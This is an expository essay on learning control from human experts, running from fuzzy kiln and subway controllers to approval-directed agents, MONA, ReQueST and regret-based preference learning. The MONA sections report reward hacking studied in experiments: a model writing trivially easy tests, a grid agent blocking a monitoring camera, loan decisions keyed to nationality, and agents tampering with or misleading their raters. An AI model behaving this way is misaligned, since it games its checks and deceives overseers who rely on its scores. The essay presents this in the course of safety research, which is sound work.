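Cement kilns are a better test, because the model-based attempts had failed there. The example in UNIDO's paper uses two signals. One is the free lime in the clinker, which is high when the material has not burned enough, and the other is the trend in the force that turns the kiln. With three levels for each there are nine rules. In the worked case, free lime is "high" to degree 0.85 and "OK" to degree 0.07, while the force is "constant" to degree 0.75 and "dropping" to degree 0.08. Each rule's fuel correction counts in proportion to how well the rule fits, and the computer adds them up:

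0.75 × 150 + 0.08 × 300 + 0.07 × 150 = 147 litres per hour of extra fuel (148 in the paper, which rounds each term first)

The engineer who described this system wrote that the computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, but that it took over much of the dull routine. F.L. Smidth began selling the system in 1980. Ten years later, Ostergaard and Gadeberg reported that a considerable number of kilns had it and that it was usually in control 85–90% of the time. Both accounts come from the seller, and time in control does not measure how well the kilns ran. Still, plants kept the system switched on, which they had never done with the model-based ones.

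Start-up was an exception. Operators brought the kiln to 70–100% of its normal load by hand before switching on the controller, even though a kiln is at considerable risk of damage during start-up. The controller in the 1990 patent can take over at 30–35%, but the engineers had to write a separate set of rules for this.

Lee lists trains, container cranes, lifts, car transmissions and water treatment among the later applications of fuzzy control, and engineers have since built fuzzy controllers for insulin pumps. Lee considers it suited to complex processes that a skilled person can control "without the knowledge of their underlying dynamics". The rules can come from interviews or questionnaires, from records of what operators do, or from a program that learns them. They can also come from a verbal model of the process, so fuzzy control doesn't always avoid modelling. Lee found no systematic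 way to design such a controller, so designers relied on trial and error.

Some operators' rules include a small piece of a model. Babuška's lecture slides, *Knowledge based fuzzy control*, reproduce rules from a textbook for kiln operators, with a reason beside each one. When the temperatures are fine but oxygen is low, the operator should cut the fuel slightly "to raise percentage of oxygen". That reason is a prediction of the action's effect. A controller can work by storing only the condition and the action, but then nobody can tell from the controller when the reason has stopped being true.

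Later kiln systems brought some prediction back. According to ABB, an engineering company that sells such systems, most operators react to disturbances instead of predicting them, so they run the kiln with a margin of safety. ABB's system follows the strategy of the best operators but adds a model of key parts of the process, so it can act before a disturbance arrives. ABB has a commercial interest in this criticism of operators, but it is plausible, since a controller that copies operators will also copy their caution.

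### Stability

At the 1976 workshop, one engineer objected that fuzzy control had no theory of stability, so nobody could prove that a fuzzy controller would settle down instead of swinging ever more widely. Mamdani replied that stability proofs always use a mathematical model, which may be inexact, so they never justify full confidence. He added that rules based on common sense can't produce a runaway, and that tuning can cure milder oscillations.

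The first reply has some merit, but a proof at least states assumptions that an engineer can check. The second reply is overstated. In British Steel's simulations, published in the same volume edited by Mamdani and Gaines, the fuzzy controller became unstable when engineers turned its response up far enough, though more gradually than the conventional one. Mamdani was more cautious about where to use the method. When another participant said it would never suit fast, precise defence systems, he agreed and said it was useful for certain applications, such as cement kilns.

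### From rules to ratings

Fuzzy control needs an expert who can put a skill into words, and a system with few enough signals for the expert's rules to cover. With seven levels per signal, two signals have 49 combinations and four have 2,401. The expert can skip many of these because neighbouring fuzzy rules overlap, but nobody could write rules for everything a chatbot might say.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a method that requires less from the expert. For each action it could take, an AI agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate that action after thinking about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. The rating, called approval, reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be, before anyone has seen the result. The overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the agent can learn to predict the ratings from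 examples.

Christiano contrasts this with an agent that pursues a goal. If the designers get the goal slightly wrong, a capable agent has a reason to resist correction and hide the problem. An agent guided by an overseer's ratings will probably do mediocre work if the ratings are careless, and somebody will notice. This assumes the overseer isn't careless enough to approve actions that conceal the agent's mistakes.

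A useful rating has to show how bad a mistake is as well as whether an action is a mistake. In the terms used earlier, it has to resemble an advantage. In an example from Christiano, an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and it believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. But if the overseer would rate driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9 and the agent takes the detour.

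### Three objections to approval

In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano answers three objections from researchers who prefer an agent that learns what people want and then works out how to achieve it.

One objection is that goals are easier to learn than behaviour, because the simplest description of a good policy is often a goal combined with a world model. For the braking car, "don't hit anything" and the braking equation are shorter than a list of what to do at every speed and distance. Christiano replies with a thought experiment in which someone has to win an alien's approval. That person could watch how aliens behave, infer what they want, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can do the same, so in the long run it should earn at least as much approval as an agent built to pursue inferred goals.

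This seems right, but it limits what approval achieves. An agent that helps people get what they want has to predict the results of its actions. Christiano's reply removes the world model from the objective, but the agent still contains one, which people may not be able to inspect.

The next objection is that ratings of individual decisions are expensive, while data on which actions cause which outcomes and on what people want is plentiful. Christiano answers that the agent can use that data to predict approval. It needs only enough ratings to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes. Here too the agent is learning about consequences. If the overseer's ratings depart from that hypothesis in some area, a handful of examples may not reveal the discrepancy.

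The last and most serious objection is that an agent taking only actions its overseer approves of can't make better decisions than the overseer can recognise, and people would eventually like AI systems to make better decisions than any human. Christiano proposes to strengthen the overseer in stages. A person judges a simple agent, then the person and that agent together judge a more capable one, and so on. This works as long as each team can evaluate the next agent's actions. Evaluating a plan is often easier than thinking of it, so the team doesn't have to be as capable as the agent in every way. Arbital's essay gives reasons for optimism but doesn't demonstrate that the proposal works, which depends on how well the overseers judge.

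An approval-directed agent may end up inferring people's goals, but Christiano argues that it would still differ from an agent built to do that from the start. Because it seeks approval, it would treat the inferred goals as an approximation and could depart from them when following them would lead to something its users would object to, which an agent built to pursue those goals would have no reason to do.

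### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a version of this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. They were most concerned about multi-step hacks, which need at least two actions to get the high score. An overseer may see nothing wrong with any single action.

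Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these strategies because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. In state sᵢ, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes everything after the first term and puts the overseer's approval in its place:

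rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training optimizes over only one step, so the overseer has to account for any longer-term effects.

In the braking car example, the car is 26 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. Braking and waiting earn the same immediate reward, but waiting even a tenth of a second makes a crash certain. Ordinary reinforcement learning would discover this by crashing. Under MONA, the car brakes because the overseer foresees the crash and approves of braking. If the overseer doesn't foresee the crash, training won't correct the mistake.

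### What the agent gains by tampering

A system that learns from ratings might try to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues prove when it has an incentive to do so. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity, in their terms, if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the current state and reward and all later ones. Under MONA, it has one over the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later, because later rewards don't appear in what MONA maximises.

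Suppose an agent could break into the computer that records its ratings and raise all the future ones. With ordinary training, the break-in could increase the agent's reward for the rest of the task, so the agent has a reason to do it even if the step itself scores badly. MONA scores the break-in only by the overseer's approval of that step, and an overseer who understood it would rate it very low.

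The theorem does not protect the current rating, because an agent still gains if it can make the overseer think a bad action is good, for example by describing it misleadingly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent might explain each action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make such deception more likely. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, so it does not rule out a tendency to cheat that an AI system might have acquired elsewhere.

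### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. Another language model scored these from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but ignored how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote a program, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

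This encourages the model to write easy tests. For example, if the task is to detect prime numbers, it could choose ten inputs that aren't prime. All ten tests would be correct, but a program that always answers "no" would pass them all.

Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests of this kind. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the model never saw. MONA produced better programs, with a lower measured score. Both methods used the same ratings and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second. Both models tried the trick during training, so MONA didn't succeed merely because its model never came across it.

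The set-up was somewhat artificial. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to give the training something to improve. They think this subtly affected how it learned.

The other experiment used a simple simulated grid, which allowed for longer plans. An agent has to push one block into a hole. It gets 1 point for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step that doesn't put one in. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. The agent can instead push a block in front of the camera, then put both blocks in the hole and score twice. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalty for the extra steps is always smaller than the point for the second block.

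The agent pushed in a single block as intended when its optimisation horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was longer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task properly in 7.7%, while those trained with MONA cheated in none and did it properly in 99.9%.

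The approval in the grid experiment was unusually good because Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended, so it reflected exactly how useful every move was. MONA did without a world model here only in the sense that the overseer's approval supplied the foresight instead of the agent. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent did the task properly less often. Letting it look a few steps further ahead restored most of its performance, and even with large errors they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn the trick.

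### When approval follows the outcome

An overseer should predict how useful an action will be, even when it could wait and see the result. If approval depends on the result, an early step in a successful trick earns high approval because the trick succeeded. This gives the early step credit for later rewards, which MONA was meant to prevent.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this with simulated loan applications. A language model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the data they built, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so a model could score higher by using nationality. When another language model rated the rewriting without seeing the decision, the decisions of the model trained with MONA didn't depend on nationality.

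The researchers then had a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, make the loan decision from the rewritten text, and instead used the score for that decision as the approval for the rewriting. The reward hacking returned, and changing only the nationality on an application changed the decisions. MONA stops an agent from starting a reward hack that it would finish in a later step, but here the frozen model could finish it.

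Approval can depend on outcomes to a greater or lesser extent. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What remains a problem |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer then finished the task | The agent can't use any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer still has to see why the action helps |
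| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful trick and not say that it is one |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the score | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the consequences | Only tricks that the simulator can't reproduce lose their reward |
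| Has the agent finish the task for real and uses the score | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and their main experiments used it.

The order is a conjecture about incentives, and most of it is untested. If it is right, it conflicts with a suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues, from the case for modelling first, that wise people might judge the outcomes a world model predicts. Their judgements would be near the bottom of the table if they were also used to train the agent. This would matter less if the judgements were used only to check an agent trained in some other way.

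### What MONA leaves unsolved

Single-step hacks are still possible. In the programming experiment, a model could score well without any help from the earlier step by writing a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected answer. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is also hacking in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, if designers keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. They don't know how small the steps would have to be for a very capable system.

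An agent trained with MONA can also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with the help of a move that looked like a blunder to top professionals, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer would have rated the move low, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go this would be only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the stated objective may be wrong, the overseer can't tell whether a high-scoring strategy they don't understand is a brilliant discovery or a hack.

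In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for more capable systems than those then in use, or for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

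### Approval that has to be learned

Unlike the overseer in the grid experiment, most overseers cannot calculate the exact value of every action. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that exact approval with a learned version. One simple statistical model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two.

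The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. It trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and most of Heath's configurations ran only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent which fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent might have learned to do the task properly, to block the camera, or both.

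The design also made the overseer's job easier in one respect. Training the second model required examples already labelled as hacks, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognise a hack.

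## The case for having experts judge predicted behaviour

An expert who rates an action before it is taken has to predict its results. A dynamics model can make that prediction instead, leaving the expert to judge whether the predicted result is good. The controller then chooses its actions based on those judgements.

For the braking car, a program would use the braking equation to make short films of a car approaching an obstacle, and experienced drivers would judge them. The drivers could see where the car stopped, so they wouldn't need to know that b is 8 m/s². The engineers who wrote the equation wouldn't have to decide how late a car may brake before it frightens its passengers.

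The main argument for this division is that facts and values come from different people and change for different reasons. Suppose worn brakes reduce b from 8 to 6 m/s². A gap of 30 m at 20 m/s would no longer be enough, so drivers who had labelled approaches by speed and gap would have to relabel them. Drivers who had judged results would dislike collisions and sudden stops as much as before, so only the equation would need correcting. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar reason for learning a reward function instead of a policy or an advantage: the reward function is compact and still applies when the dynamics change.

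### Drivers' criteria on the Sendai subway

Engineers at Hitachi divided the work this way in the early 1980s, when they wanted a computer to stop subway trains as smoothly and accurately as a skilled driver. Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara (2002), in *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control*, an English version of their 1983 paper, explain that this was hard because the strength of the brakes varied. The deceleration at each of the nine brake settings, called notches, could be 30% above or below its nominal value, depending on the brake pads, the air pressure and the load. From 36 km/h, full braking stops a train in 35 m at the nominal rate, 50 m with the weakest brakes they considered, and 27 m with the strongest. Existing controllers followed a target speed curve designed for an average train, and changed notch often to stay on it.

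An ordinary fuzzy rule, like those for the steam engine, goes from the present state to an action. Yasunobu and colleagues wrote train-control rules that start from the predicted result of an action. A typical rule is to choose a notch if it would stop the train accurately and comfortably, where "accurate" and "comfortable" are fuzzy sets based on what skilled drivers call good. Every tenth of a second, the computer predicted where the train would stop under each candidate notch, scored the results and picked the highest-scoring notch. The criteria came from drivers, who cared about comfort, running time and stopping in the right place. Drivers held a notch if it would stop the train well enough, and otherwise changed to one that would stop it accurately.

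Suppose the permitted error is 0.5 m and the current notch would carry the train 2 m too far. A "good stop" scores 1 within the permitted error. Beyond it, the score is the permitted error divided by the miss, so the current notch scores 0.5/2 = 0.25. Braking one notch harder would stop the train 0.1 m short. A change of notch must be comfortable and meet the stricter test of an "accurate stop", which gives 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.83. The comfort score stays at 0 for one second after a one-notch change, then rises to 1 over the next half-second. A rule's score is the lowest of its parts' scores. If the last change was three seconds ago, the harder notch scores 0.83 and the computer chooses it over the current one. If the last change was 0.8 seconds ago, the harder notch scores 0 and the computer waits.

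In simulations with weak, normal and strong brakes on three gradients, the train stopped within 10 cm of the target, with about half as many notch changes as under a conventional controller. The conventional controller followed its target speed curve better, but Yasunobu and colleagues didn't think this mattered for driving a train.

Yasunobu (1987), in *A Proposal of Fuzzy Logic Control Method Based on Human Control Strategies*, reports that engineers were applying the method to a real subway and a container crane. The subway opened in Sendai, Japan, that July. According to Togai (1990), whose company sold fuzzy-logic chips, the authorities gave permission only after 300,000 simulations and 3,000 runs with empty trains. Later accounts report that the controller outperformed human drivers. One of them, *Fuzzy Control Strategies in Human Operator and Sport Modeling* (2009), also cites a 10%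 energy saving, but that figure comes from simulations.

Engineers turned what the drivers said into formulas, and the drivers never judged predictions themselves. In the formulas, "comfort" only means that the notch hasn't changed recently. This was feasible because there were only a few criteria, each depending on one or two numbers.

### ReQueST

When nobody can write the criteria as formulas, a person can judge the predictions directly. Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, does this with a learned dynamics model to teach an agent about unsafe states it has never visited. Leike and Reddy's summary of the work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), gives the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss. With earlier methods, a person could judge such behaviour only after the agent had done it.

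ReQueST first learns a dynamics model from recorded behaviour. The recordings can be safe demonstrations, though for simplicity Reddy and colleagues used random actions. A program then searches for an imagined stretch of behaviour, τ, that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful a person's verdict on τ would be, p(τ) is how likely τ is according to the dynamics model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Each of the four versions of J produces a different kind of film. The last column describes what these films looked like in a racing game.

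| What the program looks for | Purpose | Result in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain reward | To find where a label would teach the most | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | To expose reward hacking | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | To collect examples of danger | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
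| Most novel | To cover behaviour unlike earlier films | The car stays still |

A person labels each step of a film as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The reward for a step is the average of three fixed values, weighted by the predicted probability of each label. In one experiment the values were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe gets 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the agent prefers a neutral step, which gets 0. The program makes new films and the person labels them until the person is satisfied with the predicted rewards. The agent then uses the dynamics model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and chooses the sequence with the highest total reward.

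In that experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, but near the trap in the test. Methods that collected labels only for the agent's real behaviour never learned that the trap existed, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. It also corrected a reward hack before the agent was released. The early reward model predicted high rewards beyond the goal, so ReQueST made films of the agent going there, and the labels for these films were neutral.

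The "person" in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward. In the trap experiment, Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand, so it didn't test a learned dynamics model. They set λ to zero, so a film could show the agent jumping from its starting corner straight to the trap, although it could move only a hundredth of the map's width per step. The labels were still correct because they depended only on where the agent ended up. So at least in simple cases, an expert can judge a result without a believable account of how it came about.

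In the racing game, by contrast, films that ignored the learned dynamics were hard to understand, and ReQueST did best when every film followed them. It scored up to about 1,700 points, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. On the map, ReQueST's advantage depended on testing the agent from a different corner than the one where it had trained. When the corner was the same, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

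### Apples and a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, repeated the exercise with real people and a three-dimensional world seen from the agent's point of view. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of a platform. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world as safely as they could, which provided the data for the dynamics model. Judging the films took only 10 hours. Contractors drew a curve under each film to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, instead of choosing labels.

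The agent collected two apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. The contractors' mistakes caused all the falls during training. An agent trained by trial and error collected all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform.

Another version had no cliff, but the distance between two blocks determined the trial-and-error agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST's agent did the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of the films.

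Part of the objective still came from a formula. The contractors' curves rose as the agent got closer to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus whenever the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

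### Driving in a dream

In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested DROPJ, a successor to ReQueST, on the racing game with real users. ReQueST kept the user waiting over three minutes while it computed one film of 50 steps. With DROPJ, the user drives inside the learned model for about five minutes, sometimes crashing on purpose, and the program cuts the recordings into clips. The user then sees pairs of clips and says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

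The reasons affect what the system learns. If one clip is safe and the other isn't, the safe one counts as fully preferred, with a weight of 1. If both are safe, the better one gets only 0.75. With these weights the car spent almost no time on the grass, compared with 6.3% of its steps when every preference had a weight of 1. Its average score fell from 2,423 to 2,097 because it slowed down for bends. These are averages over ten drives in a simple game, so like the results for the apples, they are early evidence.

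A harder version of the game complicates the idea that values can be kept apart from facts. It added potholes and other cars, with a separate weight for hitting each. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the weight for hitting cars from 1 to 0.98, the agent hit more cars, as they expected, but it also hit slightly more potholes because the collisions knocked it into them. The weights were supposed to express only how bad each kind of accident was, but choosing them well also required knowing how one accident leads to another.

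### A sound judgement of the wrong thing

An expert who judges predicted behaviour sees only the model's output. Suppose the model of the braking car still sets the deceleration b to 8 m/s² after wear has reduced it to 6 m/s². If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 26 m from an obstacle, the film shows it stopping with a metre to spare, and a driver reasonably calls that acceptable. The real car would hit the obstacle at 9.4 m/s.

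How much damage the error does depends on whether the driver's verdict applies to the result or the action. If it applies to the result, stopping a metre short is still acceptable, and the controller can replan with the same reward function once somebody corrects the model. If it applies to the action, the system has learned that braking at 26 m is good, and correcting the model won't undo that. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes a way to repair dynamics models with human feedback, describes a maze in which the model wrongly lets an agent pass through walls. A person asked which path is better may choose the one through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and the reward model then reinforces the error.

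Rahtz and colleagues saw milder versions of this. Apples in the films appeared and disappeared, and long scenes sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. They suspect that this poor quality caused most of the reward model's mistakes. They had hoped to check the finished agent inside the learned model before releasing it, but the predictions weren't accurate enough. They instead chose the reward model's settings by testing how well the agent did in the "real" world, which would be unsafe if the cliff were real.

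One remedy is to train several dynamics models (an ensemble) and distrust any film on which they disagree. ReQueST's ensemble consists of reward models, so their disagreement shows only uncertainty about what the person wants. An ensemble of dynamics models would catch some errors, but models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Five models trained on dry roads may all predict that a car will stop in about 25 m, and all be wrong on ice. Shared mistakes matter more once a planner's search favours actions that the models wrongly predict will go well.

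The system can also flag uncertain predictions, or let the expert decline to judge them. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to give a score of zero when a film was too blurry to follow. But zero was also the score for looking at a blank wall, so the reward model couldn't distinguish an unclear film from one in which nothing happened. A separate label for unclear films would fix that, but it wouldn't help with films that are sharp but inaccurate. As video models improve, more of their errors will presumably be of this kind.

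*RENEW* instead asks people which of two films is physically plausible, and uses their answers to correct the dynamics model. Most people can see that a car shouldn't pass through a wall, but few could tell from a film whether it should have stopped in 25 m or 33 m. This remedy also loses part of the original appeal, because the expert now has to know something about the dynamics.

The most direct remedy is to add real failures and near-misses to the data. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past accidents and controlled ones, such as a vehicle gently stopping against foam barriers. Near-misses may be enough when danger comes on gradually. When Rahtz and colleagues retrained their system without recordings of falls, the agent was about as safe as before, presumably because the contractors had already marked down any approach to the edge. Some dangers give no warning. In their example,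 a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, and the cup is safe until the robot lets go. Practising with plastic cups might help, if the model's predictions carry over to porcelain.

The Sendai engineers had an easier problem, because their model could be checked each time the train braked. When a notch had stayed the same for about two seconds, the computer calculated the true deceleration from the distance travelled and used it in its next prediction. This correction works for a quantity that instruments can measure within seconds, under conditions much like those of the next few seconds, but it isn't available for a model of how patients respond to a chatbot's advice.

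An expert may be unable to judge behaviour even from an accurate film. Reddy and colleagues doubt that a user could meaningfully rate the management of a public transport system or a long sequence of drug treatments. An agent that plans for high predicted reward also has an incentive to find outcomes that only look good in the film, a danger that Farquhar and colleagues see in training agents on judged outcomes. ReQueST's highest-reward films can expose such outcomes before the agent is released, but only if a person can recognise them.

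Clips also end before showing all the consequences of the behaviour. Kazantzidis and colleagues noticed that users marked down clips in which the car was heading for a distant obstacle, even when it hadn't hit anything by the end, so the users were adding their own prediction to the model's.

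## Whether expert judgements already contain the dynamics

The users who marked down a car for heading towards a distant obstacle were judging it partly on what they predicted would happen. If experts generally do this, their judgements already supply part of what a dynamics model would, and a builder who learns from those judgements may not need one. But such judgements go out of date when the dynamics change, even if the experts still want the same things.

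### Summed reward or regret

Suppose an expert watches two clips of the same length and says which is better. Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that the expert adds up the reward earned during each clip and tends to prefer the larger sum. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) proposes that the expert compares regret instead. The regret of an action is the negative of its advantage, and the regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its actions.

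Both accounts allow for some inconsistency. The probability that the expert prefers clip 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂))

where a clip's score is either its summed reward or its summed advantage.

The two accounts differ even in a simple task. An agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal and nothing before that, with γ = 0.9. Three steps from the goal, its best option is to walk straight there, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

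| Action, from three steps away | Reward now | Value of the next state | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |
| Step away from the goal | 0 | 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 | −0.154 |

Neither step gives any reward, so an expert who compares summed reward has no preference. An expert who compares regret prefers the step towards the goal with a probability of 54%, or 96% if the reward for reaching the goal is 20 instead of 1. The expert can judge reward from what is on the screen alone, but needs a model of the dynamics to judge regret, because that depends on how far each step leaves the agent from the goal and what the agent could do from there.

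Knox and colleagues give an example similar to the braking car. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

Preferences based on summed reward can also leave out information that a learner needs. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. An expert who prefers the larger sum ranks the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip last in both cases, so a learner can't tell which action to take from any number of these comparisons. An expert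 who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, even the clip that lost, and prefers the safe clip to both when the prize is 9.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best, but comparisons based on summed reward sometimes don't. In this example, inconsistent choices would help, because how often each option was chosen would show how far apart the rewards are. They don't help when a task can end at different times. Adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but it can turn an agent that hurries to the goal into one that avoids it.

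### What people's preferences follow

To find out how people judge behaviour, Knox and colleagues recruited volunteers online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a simulated grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid a dollar or two for most moves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. The researchers had set the rewards and the rules of movement, so they could calculate both scores for every clip.

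Regret predicted the choices slightly better than summed reward, though neither predicted individual choices well. The average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for tossing a coin. This means that regret typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for the coin. More direct evidence came from pairs of clips whose summed rewards differed by a fixed amount. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

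The regret account also let a program learn people's preferences from fewer comparisons. With the full data set, programs using either account drove nearly optimally, but that set included a second batch of clips that the researchers had collected specifically to help the summed-reward account. Without that batch, the program using summed reward did worse than one moving at random.

The subjects had practised driving the van and knew the map, so they were well placed to predict what would happen next. But a judgement can contain only the dynamics that the judge believes in, so someone with mistaken beliefs about the van would still have judged by regret but calculated it with the wrong dynamics. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they lack expertise.

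They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question affects which they judge. The van always moved predictably, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a good decision from a lucky one. But if this is right, a builder can partly choose whether expert judgements include the dynamics. The builder could ask "Which driver made better decisions?" to encourage the expert to predict outcomes, or ask "Which of these results is better?" and leave the prediction to someone else.

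### From comparisons to a policy

If comparisons express advantages, a program can learn from them without a dynamics model. The usual method fits a reward function to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns high reward. Hejna and colleagues skip both steps in contrastive preference learning and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

Their derivation starts from a common variant of reinforcement learning, which pays the agent a little for keeping its choices random. The agent maximises

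E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − α log π(aₜ | sₜ))]

where α sets how much randomness is worth. For this objective, the best policy π\* and its advantage A\* satisfy

π\*(a | s) = e^(A\*(s, a)/α), or equivalently A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

The logarithm of an action's probability is therefore proportional to its advantage. Suppose α is 0.07 and the best policy three steps from the goal is to step towards it 90% of the time and away from it the other 10%. The advantages are 0.07 × log 0.9 = −0.007 and 0.07 × log 0.1 = −0.161. They differ by 0.154, as in the earlier example. The better action's advantage is slightly below zero because the policy doesn't always choose it.

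Hejna and colleagues put this expression into the formula for preferences, so that a clip's score becomes

Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Only the policy π is still unknown. The program adjusts π until the formula predicts the expert's choices as well as possible, which makes the actions in preferred clips more probable relative to those in rejected clips. It never has to predict a next state or try an action. The prediction is still necessary, but the expert has already made it. A step away from the goal loses 0.154 only because of where it leaves the agent, and the expert took that into account when choosing.

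Hejna and colleagues prove that this method finds the expert's best policy if it has unlimited comparisons and the expert judges by regret with some random error. The learner must also know how much the expert discounts the future, which they admit would be hard to establish in practice. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues reduce this problem by giving rejected clips less weight, which makes the policy favour actions in the data.

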